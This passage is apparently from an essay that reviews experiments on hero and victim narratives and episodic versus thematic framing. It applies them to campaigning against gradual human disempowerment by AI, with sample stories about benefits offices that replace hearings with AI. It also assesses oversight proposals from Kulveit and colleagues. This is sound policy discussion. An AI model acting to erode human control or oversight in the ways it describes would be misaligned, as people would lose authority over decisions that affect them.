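*You are a hero!* (Chalaya, Schlaufer and Uldanov, 2024) surveyed 314 visitors to a national park in Russia about a new campfire rule. It compared a story whose hero was a park visitor with one whose hero was a firefighter, and with a message without a story. The story about the visitor increased support more than either of the others.

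No single voter can bring back human hearings the way a single visitor can follow a campfire rule that same evening. The hero in this experiment also belonged to the group that would have to obey the rule. For a law on hearings, that group would be the people who run benefits offices. A campaigner could tell them a story in which they would gladly keep their caseworkers if neighbouring offices had to do the same. This might be worth trying, because a legislature can pass a law more easily if the people it binds are asking for it.

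Raile, Shanahan and colleagues also put the reader into the story in *Narrative Risk Communication as a Lingua Franca for Environmental Hazard Preparation*. In early 2019 they posted a questionnaire to all 9,355 addresses they could identify near the Yellowstone River in Montana, where floods are a danger. Each questionnaire included a short, randomly assigned message about flooding. Some homeowners read only a definition of a flood, and others also read standard scientific language about the risk. The remaining messages added a few sentences that cast the homeowner as a hero who prepares, a victim who suffers, or a victim who becomes a hero. The researchers built these sentences from words local residents had used in interviews.

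Homeowners then rated their feelings from 1 to 5 and said how likely they were to take each of 11 precautions in the next year. The researchers combined the answers about precautions into a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares each story with the scientific message alone, for the 1,938 people in the main analysis.

| Message | Change in positive feeling | Change in intentions through positive feeling |
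|---|---|---|
| Hero | +0.34 | +0.015 |
| Victim who becomes a hero | +0.33 | +0.015 |
| Victim | +0.13 | +0.006 |

Raile and colleagues conclude that hero language encourages people to prepare by making them feel inspired or determined. This effect on intentions is small, about a twelfth of a standard deviation, and none of the stories had an additional direct effect. The feelings were not randomly assigned, so people who already meant to prepare may simply have found the message more inspiring. The study's list of positive feelings also included "attentive" and "alert", which could just mean that people read the story more carefully.

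They also asked how much people would pay, through higher taxes, prices and fees, to reduce the flood risk for the whole community. This question is more useful for gradual disempowerment, because paying to protect a community is much more like supporting a law on AI than moving one's own boiler upstairs is. The stories had no direct effect on how much people would pay, although people with stronger positive feelings would pay more.

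Telling people that they can make a difference may not make them feel that they can. Anspach and Draguljić (2025) cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which the messages advocacy groups most often use to create that feeling failed to do so.

### Victims without a villain

The victim message did poorly in Montana. Homeowners who read it rated their flood risk lower than homeowners who read only the science did. According to the researchers' model, this lower perceived risk reduced their intention to prepare by almost as much as the small rise in positive feeling increased it. In earlier sessions in the same region, Shanahan and colleagues had asked 90 people to turn a dial as they listened to similar messages. The stories with heroes produced positive responses, and the victim stories produced slightly negative ones.

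Another problem with a story about gradual disempowerment is that its victim is humanity. *There's More to the Story* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett, 2020) reviews research in which people felt less for victims, and were less willing to help, as the number of victims grew. People are also more likely to help one identified person than a group. Telling the story of a single claimant could therefore move people more, but it could also hide the structural cause.

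### Episodes and themes

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar described this danger in a 1991 book about television news. He distinguished *episodic* stories, which describe particular events and people, from *thematic* ones, which describe a wider pattern. A report about a man who lost his disability payment is episodic, while one about how the country's benefits offices got rid of hearings over ten years is thematic. Iyengar found that episodic stories lead audiences to hold individuals responsible for a social problem, and thematic stories lead them to hold society responsible.

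The individual who gets the blame is often the victim. A viewer who hears about the man's payment might conclude that he should have filled in the form properly. So a campaigner who avoids villains could still lead viewers to blame the person who was harmed, which is especially unfair.

Later tests only partly support Iyengar. Skurka and colleagues describe two experiments by Barry and others (2013), in which people who read about one obese child supported policies against childhood obesity less than people who read a general account, partly because they blamed the child. Zhou and Niederdeppe (2017) compared a story about one obese teenager with a story about several, using the same proposed solutions in both. Readers of the story about one teenager thought less about outside causes but supported the policies just as much. In another study, Niederdeppe and others (2016) added a map of areas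 with few healthy food shops to a story about one person. The map led readers to think more about outside causes and argue against them less. A campaigner with a story about one claimant could similarly add a map of the offices that no longer hold hearings.

### One mother or a whole neighbourhood

Skurka and colleagues ran their own experiment on the social determinants of health, the conditions people live in that affect their health. Their 1,975 American participants read either nothing or one of four stories, each a little under 400 words long. Two stories were about Cynthia, a mother in Philadelphia who struggles to find healthy food for her daughter. The other two were about families in Philadelphia neighbourhoods who had the same difficulty.

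All four gave the same structural explanation. There were plenty of fast-food outlets and minimarkets, no proper grocery shops, and constant advertising for unhealthy food. Then the city's health department and a local organisation called the Food Trust helped supermarkets and farmers' markets move in and gave corner shops grants to stock healthier food, and everyone's health improved.

The researchers also varied each story's moral appeal. One version used the language of equity, which they expected to appeal to Democrats, and emphasised that some districts have worse access to healthy food. The other used the language of loyalty, which they expected to appeal to Republicans, and emphasised a parent's duty to her family. Participants then rated six policies from 1 to 7, such as incentives for grocery shops and a ban on advertising junk food to children. These were the average ratings, counting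 people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| | No story | Story about Cynthia | Story about neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.92 | 5.22 | 5.13 |
| Democrats | 5.38 | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Republicans | 4.38 | 4.71 | 4.62 |

Both kinds of story raised support for the policies, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. It also did not matter whether the moral language suited the reader's party. Skurka and colleagues suspect the moral wording was too subtle for people to notice.

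The advantages and disadvantages of Cynthia's story roughly cancelled out. Readers identified more with her than with the families and felt more tenderly towards her. In the researchers' model, reactions like these raised support by about a quarter of a point, but something they had not measured removed more than half of that gain. Readers of Cynthia's story also listed slightly more thoughts about outside causes, the opposite of what Iyengar's theory predicts. The researchers suggest this happened because her story kept describing her neighbourhood. If they are right, a story about one person needn't hide the structural causes, as long as much of the text describes them.

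Skurka and colleagues also conclude that only the individual stories influenced Republicans, but the evidence for this is weak. Among Republicans, the rise of 0.33 points for the individual stories was statistically significant and the rise of 0.24 for the other stories was not. The difference between the two is tiny, and the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of the type of story depended on party.

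The experiment shows that a story with a structural cause and no named culprit can increase support for a policy, at least for a few minutes. The structural cause may not be what persuaded people, because the stories also had local heroes and a happy ending. The control group read nothing, so a list of facts might have worked just as well. The participants were 58 years old on average, and more than nine in ten were white.

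Legislators may react differently from the public. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages about childcare on US state legislators in late 2019. Some of the same researchers had already found that a story with plenty of context increased the public's support for childcare policies, and that it did better than a plain argument even among people who were unlikely to support them. With legislators, however, stories could reduce support. Winett and colleagues point out that legislators have to think about costs and trade-offs for a whole population. Schiff and Schiff's emails suggest that a story can get a legislator to click on a link, but persuading her to vote for a bill may also take information about what it would cost.

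### A rule at fault

In the Philadelphia stories, the cause is a set of conditions. Campaigners could be more specific and blame a rule, such as the finance ministry's league table. Nobody seems to have tested this separately, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

A rule is written down, and someone has the power to change it, so it gives reformers a place to push for change, which Stone thought complex causes lacked. People who followed the rule don't have to defend their character, so they may be more willing to help change it. But readers looking for a culprit may blame whoever wrote the rule. And in a market, much of the pressure doesn't come from a rule, so a storyteller would often have to blame the lack of one, such as a law requiring a human hearing.

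### The benefits office, told two more ways

The first version has a hero and a rule at fault.

> Marta Lind heard disability appeals for nineteen years. As far as she knows, nobody decided to abolish hearings. But the finance ministry ranks benefits offices by the cost of each appeal, and it doesn't count whether anyone listened. Offices that bought an AI system rose in the ranking, so Marta's office bought one too. Claimants now get an answer in two days instead of five months, but they have nobody to talk to. Marta and her former colleagues have drafted a bill that would end the ranking by cost and pay every office to offer a hearing with someone who can overrule the software.

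The story is accurate about the most important cause, and it includes the fact that the system is faster, which a minister would otherwise be quick to mention. It leaves out the yearly budget cuts and the voters who wanted lower taxes. Its claim that nobody decided to abolish hearings would be discredited if a memo showed that someone had.

Marta is the hero and the claimants are victims. The devil–angel score is +1, the highest possible, if a coder records no villain, but it falls to 0 if the coder counts the ministry as one. So the story has no villain only if readers accept that a ministry can write a harmful rule without being wicked.

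*Policy.* The bill would enact the structural remedy that the researcher proposed in the complex-cause version. Marta can't pass it herself, so campaigners could add a request that readers write to their representatives, which would give readers a small part as heroes.

The second version has one person and a structural cause.

> Daniel's illness comes and goes, and the form for his disability payment has no box for that. Four years ago he explained this to a caseworker, who restored the payment. This spring it stopped again. Daniel appealed and got his answer in two days. The AI system had applied the rules correctly, and no caseworkers were left to hear him. His office had replaced them because its budget shrank every year and the neighbouring offices had found a cheaper way to decide appeals. If his office alone brought hearings back, it would soon look too expensive to keep open. Parliament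 could guarantee a hearing at every office and pay for it.

This version explains more accurately why one office can't solve the problem. But Daniel is not a typical claimant, because most appeals would have ended the same way with a caseworker. His case also suggests a smaller remedy than the one the story is meant to support. The ministry could add a box to the form, which would help Daniel but do nothing about the hearings.

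Daniel is a victim, and the story has no villain. If a coder doesn't count parliament as a hero, the story gets the maximum score on the solidarity shift, which measures how far a story relies on victims. Some readers may still blame Daniel, so it helps that he had explained his illness before and a caseworker had believed him.

The policy offers the same guarantee as Marta's bill but would leave the league table in place. The ministry could then press offices to keep hearings as short and cheap as possible.

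Marta's version is probably better for a campaign that already has a bill, and Daniel's for getting people interested. Researchers could test both against the union's leaflet, which accuses the ministry and the software company. They should ask readers about the hearing, the league table and the missing box separately, because a reader moved by Daniel's story might want only the box.

### A remedy that somebody can carry out

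Both versions end with a bill because parliament controls all the benefits offices. The experiments also included remedies. The park in Russia had a rule that people could support, the homeowners in Montana had 11 precautions to choose from, and the readers in Philadelphia's case saw a remedy that had already worked. None of these studies tested a story without a remedy, but such a story would at least leave a willing reader with nothing to support.

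Kulveit and colleagues' summary of gradual disempowerment has this problem, though the rest of their paper contains many proposals. A proposal can serve as the moral of a story only if an identifiable body has the authority to carry it out and the action is specific enough for people to check whether it has happened. By that standard, the main proposals compare roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Who could carry it out | Would it work as a moral? |
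|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight of critical decisions | A legislature | Yes, if the law lists the decisions |
| Limit AI's autonomy in particular fields, or its ownership of assets | A legislature or regulator | Yes |
| Tax AI revenues and subsidise human participation in key sectors | A legislature | Yes, if it names the sectors |
| Measure AI's share of GDP and of major company decisions | A statistical office | Yes, but measuring protects nobody by itself |
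| Make AI systems or their outputs understandable to people | A regulator | Partly, because someone has to define "understandable" |
| Develop AI delegates that argue for people's interests | AI developers | Partly, because people would need a way to check their loyalty |
| Encourage cultural norms that support human influence | Nobody in particular | No |
| Make institutions robust to human obsolescence | Unclear | Not until someone explains how |
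| Learn how to align a whole civilisation of people and AI systems | Researchers and those who fund them | Only as a request for research money |

Kulveit and colleagues have limited confidence in most of the proposals that best suit a story. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mainly stopgaps, because the limits sacrifice some of the value AI could create and companies will try to get around them. They put more hope in understanding how whole societies could stay aligned with human interests, but they say nobody yet has a compelling picture of what that would look like. A campaigner can honestly ask for a stopgap, as long as she doesn't promise it will solve the whole problem.

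*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It recommends a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military AI and suggests that repeated measurements might detect the process early. A published figure for the share of appeals that a human decides could accompany a story like Daniel's, much as the map did in the study of food shops. A ministry could begin publishing that figure next year without first settling who is to blame.

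Competition between countries, which no parliament can regulate, is harder to fit into a story of this kind. People telling such a story could still ask a government to start negotiations, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did. Voters could check whether the government had tried, although success would depend on other countries too.
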